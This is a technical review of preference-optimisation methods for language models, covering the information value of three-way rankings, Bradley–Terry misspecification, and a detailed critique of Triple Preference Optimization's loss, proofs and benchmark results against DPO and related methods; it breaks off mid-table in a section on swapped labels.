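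The same calculation for other list sizes gives 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) comparisons for a full ranking and 3K(K − 1) / [2(K + 1)] for the split version:

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value with ranking loss | Value with pair sum | Share kept by pair sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 94% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 88% |

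The ranking loss matters more for longer lists, which fits Zhu and colleagues' simulations. With the four responses per prompt in UltraFeedback, the difference is only about 6%. Training language models with ranking losses can show whether such a small advantage holds in practice.

Knowing only the best of three responses gives much less information than knowing the full order. It carries P/3, or 4/3 as much information as one comparison. By the same method, picking the best of five gives as much as 1.6 comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings of three options with picks of the best of five in two simulated control tasks, a car and a lunar lander, using 25 queries each. The two worked equally well. The calculation predicts that the ranking should do clearly better, but it assumes that the options are equally good,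 so it was unlikely to match the experiment exactly.

The value of 7/3 also depends on what the data are for. It applies when the aim is to learn all three scores, or the weights that a reward model uses across many prompts. If the only question is whether A is better than B, a direct comparison carries information of 1/4 and a ranking that includes C carries 7/24, so the third response adds only a sixth. If C is so poor that it always comes last, it adds almost nothing.

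### One independent comparison or 7/3

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, appear to give a much lower value. They show that a ranking of K items yields K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, so three responses yield one comparison, the same as a pair.

Wang and colleagues' figure counts only pairs with no response in common. In a ranking of A, B, C and D, the Plackett–Luce model makes the result of A against B independent of the result of C against D, so a ranking of four yields two independent comparisons. With three responses, any second pair must reuse one from the first. They count only independent comparisons because their method compares the same two items many times and estimates the difference in their rewards from the average result. Overlapping comparisons still carry information about the scores, and the calculation above includes it after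 allowing for the overlap. Both figures are therefore correct, since three responses give one independent comparison but as much information as 7/3 independent comparisons.

Wang and colleagues doubt that even their smaller gain is real. One use of their result is to put several copies of A and B in the same list and treat the ranking as several independent comparisons. They think a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently, and suggest that the benefit may be an artefact of the Plackett–Luce model. The objection also applies, less strongly, to rankings of three different responses. A labeller who likes bullet points will probably apply that taste to all three, whereas the model assumes that each choice has independent random error. The true gain could then be smaller than 7/3.

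### When preferences don't follow the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study what training finds if no set of scores explains the choices. They show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model by this measure, and that model depends on which pairs the developers collected.

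Suppose people's preferences are circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit them perfectly but predict that A beats C 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. More labels of the same kind would not correct either error.

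Asking for rankings also changes the data. In any ranking, at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true, so their rates can't average more than 67%. People who would produce the 73% cycle when judging pairs separately therefore can't produce it by ranking. When the Plackett–Luce assumption fails, the ranking loss and the pair sum can also converge on different scores, and the 27/28 figure no longer applies to the difference between them.

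Pukdee and colleagues simulated a mild violation of the Bradley–Terry model using 16 items and a small neural network. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining difference arose mainly because the model could not represent the true preferences.

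They also show that the Bradley–Terry model is certain to fit if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from a "good" source and a "bad" one. Independence is doubtful if, for example, someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

Two further properties of the data, margin and connectivity, affect how many comparisons a model needs to order responses correctly. Margin is the difference between two true scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the order is still right. Connectivity measures how tightly the training comparisons constrain the score differences that matter in the test. Pukdee and colleagues' main bounds for these properties assume that a correct set of scores exists, and an appendix covers the case where none does.

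A third response can help with connectivity. If each response had its own unrelated score, comparing only A with B would leave C's score undetermined, and connectivity across the three would be zero. Comparing A with B and B with C links all three. By Pukdee and colleagues' definition, spreading the same number of comparisons over all three pairs doubles the connectivity. Language models can partly make up for missing comparisons because they generalise from similar responses.

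A comparison gives the most information about scores when the responses are equally good, but such responses are also the hardest to put in order. Saeidi and colleagues require the three responses in a triple to differ by at least half a point. This probably makes the order easier to learn, but it also makes each comparison more predictable and so less informative about the exact scores.

Pukdee and colleagues measured both properties on real data. They trained a separate linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts with new labels from a stronger reward model.

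| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, and UltraFeedback combined the largest margin with fairly high connectivity. But UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences. In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

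### From better scores to better answers

The efficiency results concern estimates of scores, and a model trained on better estimates may still write poor answers. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which the fitted rewards converge in their measure of error, yet a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable reward on average, however many comparisons are used. Such a policy can choose a response that the data rarely cover and the fit overrates. Rankings don't remove this problem, though in this case a pessimistic rule that marks down poorly covered responses does.

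DPO also departs from the assumptions behind the 7/3 figure. Its features change during training, the same parameters determine both the implicit rewards and the text the model generates, and developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. A more precise estimate helps little if the labels are systematically wrong, for example because the judge favours long answers.

The theory doesn't account for how long labelling takes either. On the figures above, ranking three responses gives more information per unit of time than judging one pair only if it takes less than 7/3 times as long. If it takes three times as long, judging three separate pairs would be more informative, though that would need six responses. This comparison doesn't settle whether a developer should spend the effort on another response or another prompt.

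A method gets the full 7/3 only if its loss uses the whole ranking of the three responses. TPO imitates the gold response but never compares it with the other two. Its preference term therefore uses one comparison per triple, and the theory of rankings gives no estimate of what the imitation adds.

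## The loss function of Triple Preference Optimization

The loss of Triple Preference Optimization (TPO) compares the preferred response in each triple with the rejected one and separately trains the model to imitate the gold response. Saeidi and colleagues released the method in May 2024, revised the paper in February 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year. The revision kept the loss and added a length-controlled version, TPO-L.

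### An entropy bonus instead of a reference model

TPO's derivation replaces the KL penalty in DPO's starting objective with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) + β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible response. The bonus discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one high-scoring answer. The best policy for this objective is

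π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This is DPO's formula without the reference probability. In the earlier example with three possible responses, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, DPO's ideal probabilities were 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Without the reference model they are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

The remaining steps match DPO's. Solving for the reward gives β log π*(y | x) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The implicit reward is therefore β log π(y | x), and the preference term of the loss is

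−log σ( β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) )

DPO has exactly this loss when its reference model is uniform, giving every response the same probability. With N possible responses, both reference log-probabilities in the DPO loss are −log N and cancel. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is log N − H(π), so penalising it is equivalent to rewarding entropy. The chip maker Cerebras has an option in its DPO code to ignore the supplied reference model and implicitly use a uniform one.

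A uniform reference describes language poorly, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and responses of 100 tokens, log N is about 1,082. If only one answer made sense, its reward would have to exceed the gibberish's by about 108 at β = 0.1, or 11 at β = 0.01, for the ideal policy to give it half the probability. The gap could be smaller with many sensible answers, but the training pairs contain no gibberish, so they give no direct information about its reward. In practice, the policy starts as a pre-trained model that already writes fluent text, and a short training run leaves most of that ability intact.

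Dropping the reference model saves memory, though DPO can save much of the same memory by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance. It also changes the initial margin, which is zero for every pair under DPO but β times the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses under TPO. A positive TPO margin means that the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, which a positive DPO margin does not guarantee.

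The drawback is that length directly affects the margin. If every token has a probability of 0.5 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the initial margin is −0.69 at β = 0.01 and −6.9 at β = 0.1.

### One comparison and one demonstration

Saeidi and colleagues argue that the preference term alone trains a "pessimistic" model that does not learn the preferred responses well. This is plausible, because the term permits likelihood displacement just as DPO's loss does. Their remedy is to imitate the gold response, y_g, with a weight of α:

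−log σ( β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) ) − α log π(y_g | x)

In the earlier worked pair, the policy log-probabilities were −40 and −45. If we add a gold response with a log-probability of −38 and set α = 1 and β = 0.01, the margin is 0.05 and the preference loss is 0.668. The gold response adds 38, for a total loss of 38.67.

In an example from the documentation of Hugging Face's *TPO Trainer*, which implements the method, the prompt is "The sky is", the gold response is "a beautiful shade of blue", the preferred one is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Training makes the gold response more likely and favours "blue" over "green". The loss does not compare the gold response with either of the others.

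Saeidi and colleagues assume that the gold response ranks above the preferred one, and the preferred above the rejected, but they use this ranking only to assign each response its role. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both rise by 10, to −30 and −35, the loss stays at 38.67. A loss based on the full ranking would increase, because the preferred response goes from about seven times less likely than the gold one to about 3,000 times more likely.

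TPO therefore learns from one comparison and one demonstration, as SLiC-HF can, and not from a three-way ranking.

Because TPO leaves the gold response out of the comparison, developers could combine responses from different sources without scoring all three on one scale. The 2024 version of the paper describes gold responses as written by people or a large model such as GPT-4, and the other two as the output of smaller models. But when a dataset does contain a reliable ranking of all three, as UltraFeedback is meant to, TPO uses only one of the three pairwise comparisons.

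The gradient of the loss for one triple is

−α ∇ log π(y_g | x) − β · σ(β log π(y_l | x) − β log π(y_w | x)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Training therefore pushes the probabilities of the gold and preferred responses up and that of the rejected response down. The σ factor shrinks during training, as it does in DPO, but the weight on the gold response stays at α.

### The "optimization conflict" in CPO

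If the gold and preferred responses are the same text, TPO's loss becomes CPO's, with α in place of λ. Any advantage of TPO over CPO must therefore come from using a separate gold response.

Saeidi and colleagues attribute this advantage to a partial conflict between CPO's imitation and preference objectives. They argue that the conflict arises because one objective maximises a log-probability while the other minimises one, and that it is worse when the gold response is close to the preferred one.

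Both terms of CPO's loss make the preferred response more likely, so there is no such conflict in the gradient for that response. The loss directly pushes down only the rejected response. A conflict can still arise indirectly if the two responses share much of their wording, because imitating the preferred response then tends to make the rejected one more likely too. A separate gold response would reduce that problem only if it had less in common with the rejected response than the preferred one does.

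A separate gold response could also help the comparison keep its influence on training. In CPO, imitation makes the preferred response more likely, which widens the margin and shrinks the σ factor. If imitation raises the preferred response's log-probability by 20 and the margin starts at zero, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.12 at β = 0.1, so the comparison loses most of its influence. TPO avoids this direct effect because it imitates a different text. However, at β = 0.01, the value Saeidi and colleagues used for TPO, the factor would fall only to 0.45, so the benefit would be small.

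The simplest explanation for any gain is that the gold response is better or gives the model more text to learn from. If the conflict explains the gain, a separate gold response should help even when it is no better than the preferred one. Saeidi and colleagues' tests in which the gold and preferred responses have equal scores are therefore more relevant to their explanation than tests in which the gold response is better.

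### TPO-L

TPO-L deals with the effect of length by averaging the log-probabilities in the comparison over tokens. It also subtracts a margin γ, as SimPO does:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ) − α log π(y_g | x)

The 2025 paper prints the gold term of TPO-L with the wrong sign, which would train the model to avoid gold responses. This must be a misprint, because the ordinary TPO loss has the right sign and Hugging Face describes the same imitation term for both versions.

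Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that γ takes considerable effort to tune. For the Llama 3 base model, they used 0.5, 3, 1.5 and 10 for training sets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 triples, with no obvious pattern. They list β = 0.01 for all of these runs, which is a strange choice for averaged log-probabilities. With γ = 10, the value inside σ would reach zero only if the preferred response's average log-probability per token were 1,000 higher than the rejected one's, whereas the difference in the worked pair is 0.1.

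The σ factor would therefore stay close to 1 for every pair, whether or not the policy already ranked it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues got degenerate text from a loss without this weighting, but their loss consisted only of the comparison. If the listed settings are right, the comparison in Triple Preference Optimization is a very small addition to the imitation term.

### How much imitation outweighs comparison

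For base models, Saeidi and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.01 in ordinary TPO. With these values, the loss as written gives the gold response's log-probability a gradient weight of 1 and those of the other two responses weights below 0.01. Imitation is therefore weighted at least 100 times as heavily as the comparison, and about 200 times as heavily when the margin is near zero. The actual effect also depends on the size of each response's gradient, but a difference this large would make TPO on a base model close to supervised fine-tuning on the gold responses.

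That conclusion depends on whether the training code sums the gold term over tokens, as the formula does, or averages it. For a gold response of 200 tokens, averaging would reduce the gold term's weight from 1 to 0.005, about the same as the comparison's weight at a margin of zero.

Hugging Face's documentation specifies summed log-probabilities for the comparison in ordinary TPO and averaged ones in TPO-L, but doesn't specify either for the gold term. Averaging is plausible, because the documentation calls the calculation behind that term a cross-entropy, which common machine-learning libraries average over tokens by default.

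The table shows how much the answer changes the ratio of the gold response's gradient weight to the preferred response's. The calculation assumes that all responses have 200 tokens and that the preferred and rejected responses are equally likely.

| Method and starting model | α | β | γ | Ratio if the gold term is summed | Ratio if it is averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO, base models, 2024 version | 1 | 0.1 | – | 20 | 0.1 |
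| TPO, base models, 2025 version | 1 | 0.01 | – | 200 | 1 |
| TPO, instruction-tuned models | 0.05 | 0.01 | – | 10 | 0.05 |
| TPO-L, Llama 3 base, 10,000 triples | 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 21,000 | 105 |
| TPO-L, Mistral base, 10,000 triples | 0.05 | 2 | 1.6 | 6 | 0.03 |
| TPO-L, instruction-tuned Llama 3 | 0.05 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.005 |

In most rows, summing makes imitation the stronger term, while averaging makes the comparison at least as strong as imitation. The exception is TPO-L on the Llama 3 base model, where imitation dominates either way. The balance between imitation and comparison in TPO-L therefore varies widely between starting models, and results from one may not apply to another.

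Saeidi and colleagues explain that α is smaller for instruction-tuned models because these models have already had extensive supervised fine-tuning and need less regularisation from the gold term.

Imitating the gold responses may account for most of TPO's effect, so tests of TPO need a control run that imitates the same responses without any comparison. Setting β to zero provides this control because the preference term becomes a constant. Setting α to zero provides the opposite control, which keeps the comparison but removes imitation, and Hugging Face's trainer then skips the gold response.

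### What the proofs cover

Saeidi and colleagues adapt DPO's proof to show that the implicit reward β log π(y | x) can represent any set of Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce preferences. They also prove that no two different policies represent the same preferences. If two policies did, their rewards would differ only by a constant for each prompt, so one policy's probabilities would be a fixed multiple of the other's. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that multiple must be 1, and the policies must be identical.

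The argument is sound if the policy can be any distribution and Z(x) is finite, but it covers only the preference term. At that term's optimum, its gradient is zero, while the gold term's gradient is zero only if the policy already reproduces the distribution of gold responses. Minimizing the full TPO loss therefore generally gives a compromise between the two terms rather than the policy that the proof describes.

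Saeidi and colleagues appeal to Pareto optimality to justify the compromise. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. They cite a result about minimising one objective while keeping the other below a fixed limit, but TPO instead minimises a weighted sum of the two.

Their conclusion is still correct. Suppose a policy minimises the preference loss plus α times the gold loss, with α above zero. If another policy had a lower value on one loss and no higher value on the other, its weighted sum would be lower, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy minimises the sum.

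We can infer little about quality from this guarantee, because it holds for every positive α, including values so large that the comparison has almost no effect, and it applies equally to CPO. It also concerns an exact minimum, which a single pass through the data is unlikely to reach.

The 2025 derivation also treats response length inconsistently. Its definition of entropy includes a factor for length, but the objective in the next step and the proof in the appendix omit it. The ordinary TPO loss follows from the version without the factor.

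Keeping a length factor would have led to something closer to TPO-L. If the entropy formula divides each response's log-probability by its length, solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π*(y | x) + β/|y| + a constant for the prompt

The first part is TPO-L's implicit reward, and the second is a small bonus for short responses. The bonus differs by only 0.01β between responses of 50 and 100 tokens. This derivation does not produce the margin γ, so γ would remain a separate setting to tune.

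## The experiments on Triple Preference Optimization

TPO's largest lead over DPO on the pre-trained Llama-3-8B is 19 points, on GSM8K, and most of it seems to arise because fine-tuning had damaged the model DPO started from. When both methods start from the same model, TPO's lead is usually smaller and varies by benchmark. The main exception is an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, where TPO leads by more than 20 points on GSM8K because DPO lowered the model's score and TPO raised it.

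### Two experimental designs

In the 2025 version of their paper, Saeidi and colleagues test TPO in two settings. The Base setting starts from a pre-trained model, either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. TPO trains it in one stage on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 UltraFeedback triples. DPO and the other baselines use the same triples in two stages, first training the model to imitate the gold responses and then training it on the preferred and rejected ones. Every method therefore trains on the same text, which a fair comparison requires.

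The Instruct setting uses two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and about 60,000 prompts. Each prompt has five responses ranked by a reward model. TPO takes the best as the gold response, the worst as the rejected one, and the second, third or fourth as the preferred one. For the baselines, Saeidi and colleagues downloaded checkpoints that the developers of SimPO had already trained on the best and worst of the five responses.

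Both settings add two benchmarks to the usual ones. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MixEval-Hard is a set of difficult queries with known answers. For MixEval-Hard, GPT-3.5 checks whether a model's answer matches the known one.

The 2024 version of the paper used other models (an earlier Mistral-7B and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters) and about 10,000 triples. The 2025 version dropped those experiments, but some of them separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the starting model better than the newer experiments do.

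### Damage before preference training

With 5,000 triples, Llama-3-8B scored 51.9% on GSM8K after TPO and 32.9% after DPO. The table also gives scores for the fine-tuned checkpoints that DPO started from.

| Triples | GSM8K, checkpoint | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, TPO | MMLU, checkpoint | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.5 | 32.9 | 51.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 65.3 |
| 10,000 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
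| 20,000 | 20.3 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| 40,000 | 39.2 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 64.9 |

TPO's lead over DPO on GSM8K is 19 points with the smallest training set but only 5 or 6 with the two largest. The gap narrows because DPO improves with more data, while TPO gains almost nothing from eight times as much.

The MMLU scores suggest why. With 5,000 examples, the checkpoint was already more than six points below TPO, and DPO changed its score by only 0.2. One pass over 5,000 triples takes about 156 updates, which is too few to teach a model much about the 57 subjects in MMLU. Most likely, TPO left the pre-trained model's knowledge almost intact, while the separate fine-tuning damaged it. The pattern is stronger for Mistral-7B, whose checkpoint scored 51.0 with 5,000 examples, compared with 51.4 for DPO and 62.3 for TPO.

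Fine-tuning doesn't have to do this much harm. In the 2024 experiments, the earlier Mistral-7B still scored 60.9 after fine-tuning on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations. Those experiments also ran ORPO directly from the pre-trained models, which gives TPO a one-stage competitor. The MMLU scores were these:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 60.0 | 57.0 |
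| TPO after fine-tuning | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| ORPO from the pre-trained model | 63.3 | 58.3 |
| TPO from the pre-trained model | 63.2 | 58.4 |

ORPO and TPO score almost the same when they skip the separate fine-tuning, and TPO loses its advantage when it starts from a fine-tuned model. ORPO uses only two responses, so the third response can't be the reason for TPO's higher scores. In the 2025 Base setting, ORPO's MMLU scores were always within a point of the fine-tuned model's, so ORPO had evidently started from that model too. That made TPO the only one-stage method in the comparison.

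It is harder to say how much of the GSM8K gap comes from avoiding damage, because neither version of the paper gives scores for the untuned models. The checkpoints' GSM8K scores also vary strangely. The checkpoint fine-tuned on 20,000 gold responses scored 20.3, lower than those fine-tuned on 10,000 or 5,000, and one round of DPO then raised its score to 48.0. Preferences about general chat are unlikely to teach a model that much arithmetic, so DPO probably restored an ability, or a way of formatting answers, that fine-tuning had disrupted.

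Saeidi and colleagues cite their earlier work on DPO variants, *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025), for the point that the checkpoint DPO starts from is crucial to its results. They tested this by giving DPO more gold responses to fine-tune on while keeping the number of preference pairs at 10,000. Doubling the fine-tuning data to 20,000 responses removed most of TPO's lead on GSM8K and put DPO ahead on Arena-Hard. It also cut TPO's lead from 9.0 points to 2.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 5.3 to 2.7 on MixEval-Hard.

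TPO still led on five of the six benchmarks in that comparison, with half as many gold responses. This somewhat supports the claim that TPO needs less data, but its lead depends so much on how the baseline was fine-tuned that it is poor evidence about the loss function.

DPO also seems to have learnt very little from the smallest training set. After 5,000 examples, its implicit reward ranked 50.3% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing, while TPO's ranked 55.4% correctly. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that a response's log-probability is a better implicit reward than DPO's log ratio, but with 40,000 examples the two were nearly equal, at 66.6% and 66.3%. TPO also has an advantage on this measure before training begins, because DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response and TPO's does not.

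The Base setting is a poor test of chat ability. With 40,000 triples, TPO scored 6.9 on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 5.3. *SimPO* reports a score of 10.8 for ORPO on a Llama-3-8B model first fine-tuned on UltraChat, and Gorbatovski and colleagues reached 19.0 with a well-tuned DPO run on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These studies used different judges or models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that both Base recipes fell well short of what an 8-billion-parameter model can do. On Mistral-7B, DPO never scored above 1.4, while TPO scored between 4.3 and 7.4.

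### TPO and DPO from the same fine-tuned model

One of the 2024 experiments removes the checkpoint problem by starting TPO and DPO from the same Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat. TPO averaged 66.7 over five benchmarks and DPO averaged 64.9:

| Benchmark | DPO | TPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 59.0 | 58.0 | −1.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 46.7 | 59.1 | +12.4 |
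| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 76.6 | 76.5 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 82.1 | 80.6 | −1.5 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 59.5 | −0.5 |

TPO's average lead over DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, DPO leads by 0.8 points on average. The two methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, with 6.66 for TPO and 6.64 for DPO.

The result on Phi-2 was similar but much weaker. Starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, TPO averaged 0.2 points more than DPO, again only because of TruthfulQA. TPO trained directly from the pre-trained Phi-2 averaged about a point less than DPO and did worse on TruthfulQA in particular, scoring 45.4 against DPO's 51.5. TPO therefore doesn't consistently produce a large gain on that benchmark.

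The comparison favours TPO in one respect, because only TPO trained on the best of the three responses. DPO trained on the second-best response against the worst, on the assumption that the model had already learnt from the best one during fine-tuning. It had not, because the fine-tuning data came from UltraChat.

CPO is a closer comparison, because its loss is the same as TPO's when the gold and preferred responses are the same text. Starting from the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B, TPO beat CPO on all five benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average. But TPO trained the model to imitate the best response, while CPO trained it to imitate the second-best, which may explain the lead.

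Another 2024 experiment avoids this problem. Saeidi and colleagues ran several methods directly from the pre-trained Mistral-7B and gave the two-response methods the gold response as the preferred one. They also report a model that only imitated the gold responses. All of these runs used about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the gold response only | 4.2 |
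| DPO, gold over rejected | 5.45 |
| CPO, gold over rejected, with imitation of the gold | 6.3 |
| TPO, three combinations of α and β | 6.22, 6.61 and 6.66 |

CPO, which uses two responses, added a comparison to the imitation and raised the score by 2.1 points. Adding a third response, as TPO does, changed the score by between −0.1 and +0.4 points relative to CPO. This is the closest either version of the paper comes to directly measuring what the third response adds, but the measurement is rough. The test has only 80 questions, each score comes from a single run, and TPO had three settings while CPO had one. The paper's tables also disagree about which setting of α and β gave TPO 6.22 and which gave 6.66.

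The starting checkpoint had a larger effect than the third response in these experiments. DPO scored 5.3 on MT-Bench when the earlier fine-tuning used 10,000 gold responses and 6.6 when it used 200,000 UltraChat conversations. TPO reached about the same score in one stage with 10,000 triples, so it could be useful to a developer who has good triples but little other instruction data.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

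The Instruct setting avoids the damaged checkpoints because every method starts from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. In the table, the rank after "TPO" shows which response was used as the preferred one. Saeidi and colleagues did not report Arena-Hard scores for the starting models or for CPO and SimPO on Mistral.

| Method | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
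|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.7 | – | 40.5 | – |
| DPO | 54.5 | 40.9 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| CPO | 67.8 | 35.6 | 38.7 | – |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 35.1 | 35.3 | – |
| TPO, second | 77.2 | 42.0 | 40.6 | 26.2 |
| TPO, third | 77.8 | 42.4 | 42.5 | 26.3 |
| TPO, fourth | 78.2 | 38.9 | 42.2 | 27.2 |

On Llama 3, TPO's best Arena-Hard score is 1.5 points above DPO's. A score near 42% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The comparison also uses the best of three TPO variants, one of which scored below DPO.

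A test of batch settings shows that TPO's lead over DPO is fragile. Each update used 256 triples spread over eight GPUs, and Saeidi and colleagues changed only how many triples each GPU processed at a time. Raising that number from two to four lowered TPO's Arena-Hard score from 42.0 to 40.6 with the second response as the preferred one, and from 42.4 to 40.8 with the third. This would erase the lead. In principle the change should make almost no difference, because each update still covers the same 256 triples. Saeidi and colleagues write that smaller batches per GPU harm instruction-following, but in their own results the smaller batches scored higher.

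The Arena-Hard result for Mistral is stronger, because all three versions of TPO beat DPO by 6.3 to 7.3 points, much more than the effect of the batch split on Llama 3. On MixEval-Hard, TPO with the second response scored slightly lower than DPO (36.3 against 36.5), but with the third and fourth it scored 2.6 and 2.9 points higher. For Llama 3, however, SimPO had the highest score on that benchmark, 45.0, and TPO's best was 41.9.

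TPO's most impressive result is on GSM8K with Llama 3, where all three variants and TPO-L scored between 8.5 and 9.5 points above the starting model. This model had not been damaged by a separate fine-tuning stage, so training improved its measured performance in mathematics. The gain is also far larger than sampling error on 1,319 questions.

Some of the gain could come from how the test was run. Saeidi and colleagues took some baseline values for GSM8K and MMLU from *SimPO* instead of measuring them, so the starting model's 68.7 may not come from the same evaluation as TPO's scores. When they tested one Mistral model with a different chat template (the fixed text that marks where each turn begins), its GSM8K score rose from 40.6 to 43.2. A difference of that size would account for less than a third of the gain on Llama 3.

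TPO did not produce the same gain on Mistral, where it finished 0.2 to 2.0 points above the starting model. On Llama 3, the MMLU score fell from 67.1 to between 65.5 and 65.9 after TPO training.

CPO is again the most useful baseline, since SimPO's developers trained it to imitate the best of the five responses and prefer that response to the worst. TPO with the second response as the preferred one differs from CPO by one extra response. On Llama 3, this version of TPO led CPO by 9.4 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on Arena-Hard. Longer answers probably don't explain the Arena-Hard lead, because TPO's answers were among the three shortest on average in every setting. *RePO* (2025), a study of another DPO variant, found that CPO's answers were about 50% longer than usual and noted that Arena-Hard does not penalise length.

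This is the best evidence for a separate gold response. However, the CPO checkpoint came from another group, which chose its own balance between imitation and comparison and used its own tuning criteria. Saeidi and colleagues also trained TPO with the batch size they had found best for it at this scale. They would have had to train CPO themselves and tune it on the same benchmarks to attribute TPO's lead to the third response.

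### Does DPO harm reasoning?

In the published abstract, Saeidi and colleagues write that DPO harms the reasoning ability of language models, and they present TPO as a remedy. The main evidence of harm is from Llama 3 in the Instruct setting, where DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 68.7 to 54.5 in one table and to 49.8 in another.

The two tables probably disagree because they mix measured and borrowed values, possibly from different releases of the SimPO checkpoints. KTO's score differs even more, at 66.4 in one and 57.0 in the other. DPO's loss is large in both tables.

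The loss is also confined to mathematics. In the table with more benchmarks, DPO left the Llama 3 model's MMLU score almost unchanged (67.1 to 66.9) and raised its score on ARC from 61.0 to 64.0 and on TruthfulQA from 51.7 to 59.0. Mistral-Instruct lost only 0.2 points on GSM8K. In the Base setting, DPO raised the fine-tuned checkpoint's GSM8K score in all eight runs, by 1.8 to 27.7 points. These results would not occur if DPO generally damaged reasoning.

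DPO's effect on mathematical performance probably depends on the starting model and the preference pairs. A model that solves two-thirds of GSM8K can lose more accuracy from training on ordinary chat preferences than one that solves a quarter. Offline DPO can improve mathematical performance when the pairs are about mathematics, as it did for Lanchantin and colleagues.

Imitation may protect mathematical ability. In the table with more benchmarks, the baselines for Llama 3 divide neatly:

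| Baseline | Imitation term in the loss? | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | 67.4 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 66.6 |
| ORPO | Yes | 64.6 |
| IPO | No | 58.2 |
| KTO | No | 57.0 |
| SimPO | No | 50.7 |
| DPO | No | 49.8 |

The three methods that train the model to imitate a response all kept most of the starting model's score of 68.7, while the four that don't lost at least ten points. TPO also has an imitation term, so at least part of its lead over DPO could come from that term rather than the third response. Imitation doesn't obviously explain why TPO scored above the starting model when CPO did not.

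### Swapped labels

To test how wrong labels affect TPO, Saeidi and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in half or all of the 40,000 triples for the Llama base model. They left the gold responses unchanged, including those used in DPO's fine-tuning.

| Labels swapped | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, TPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 51.2 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
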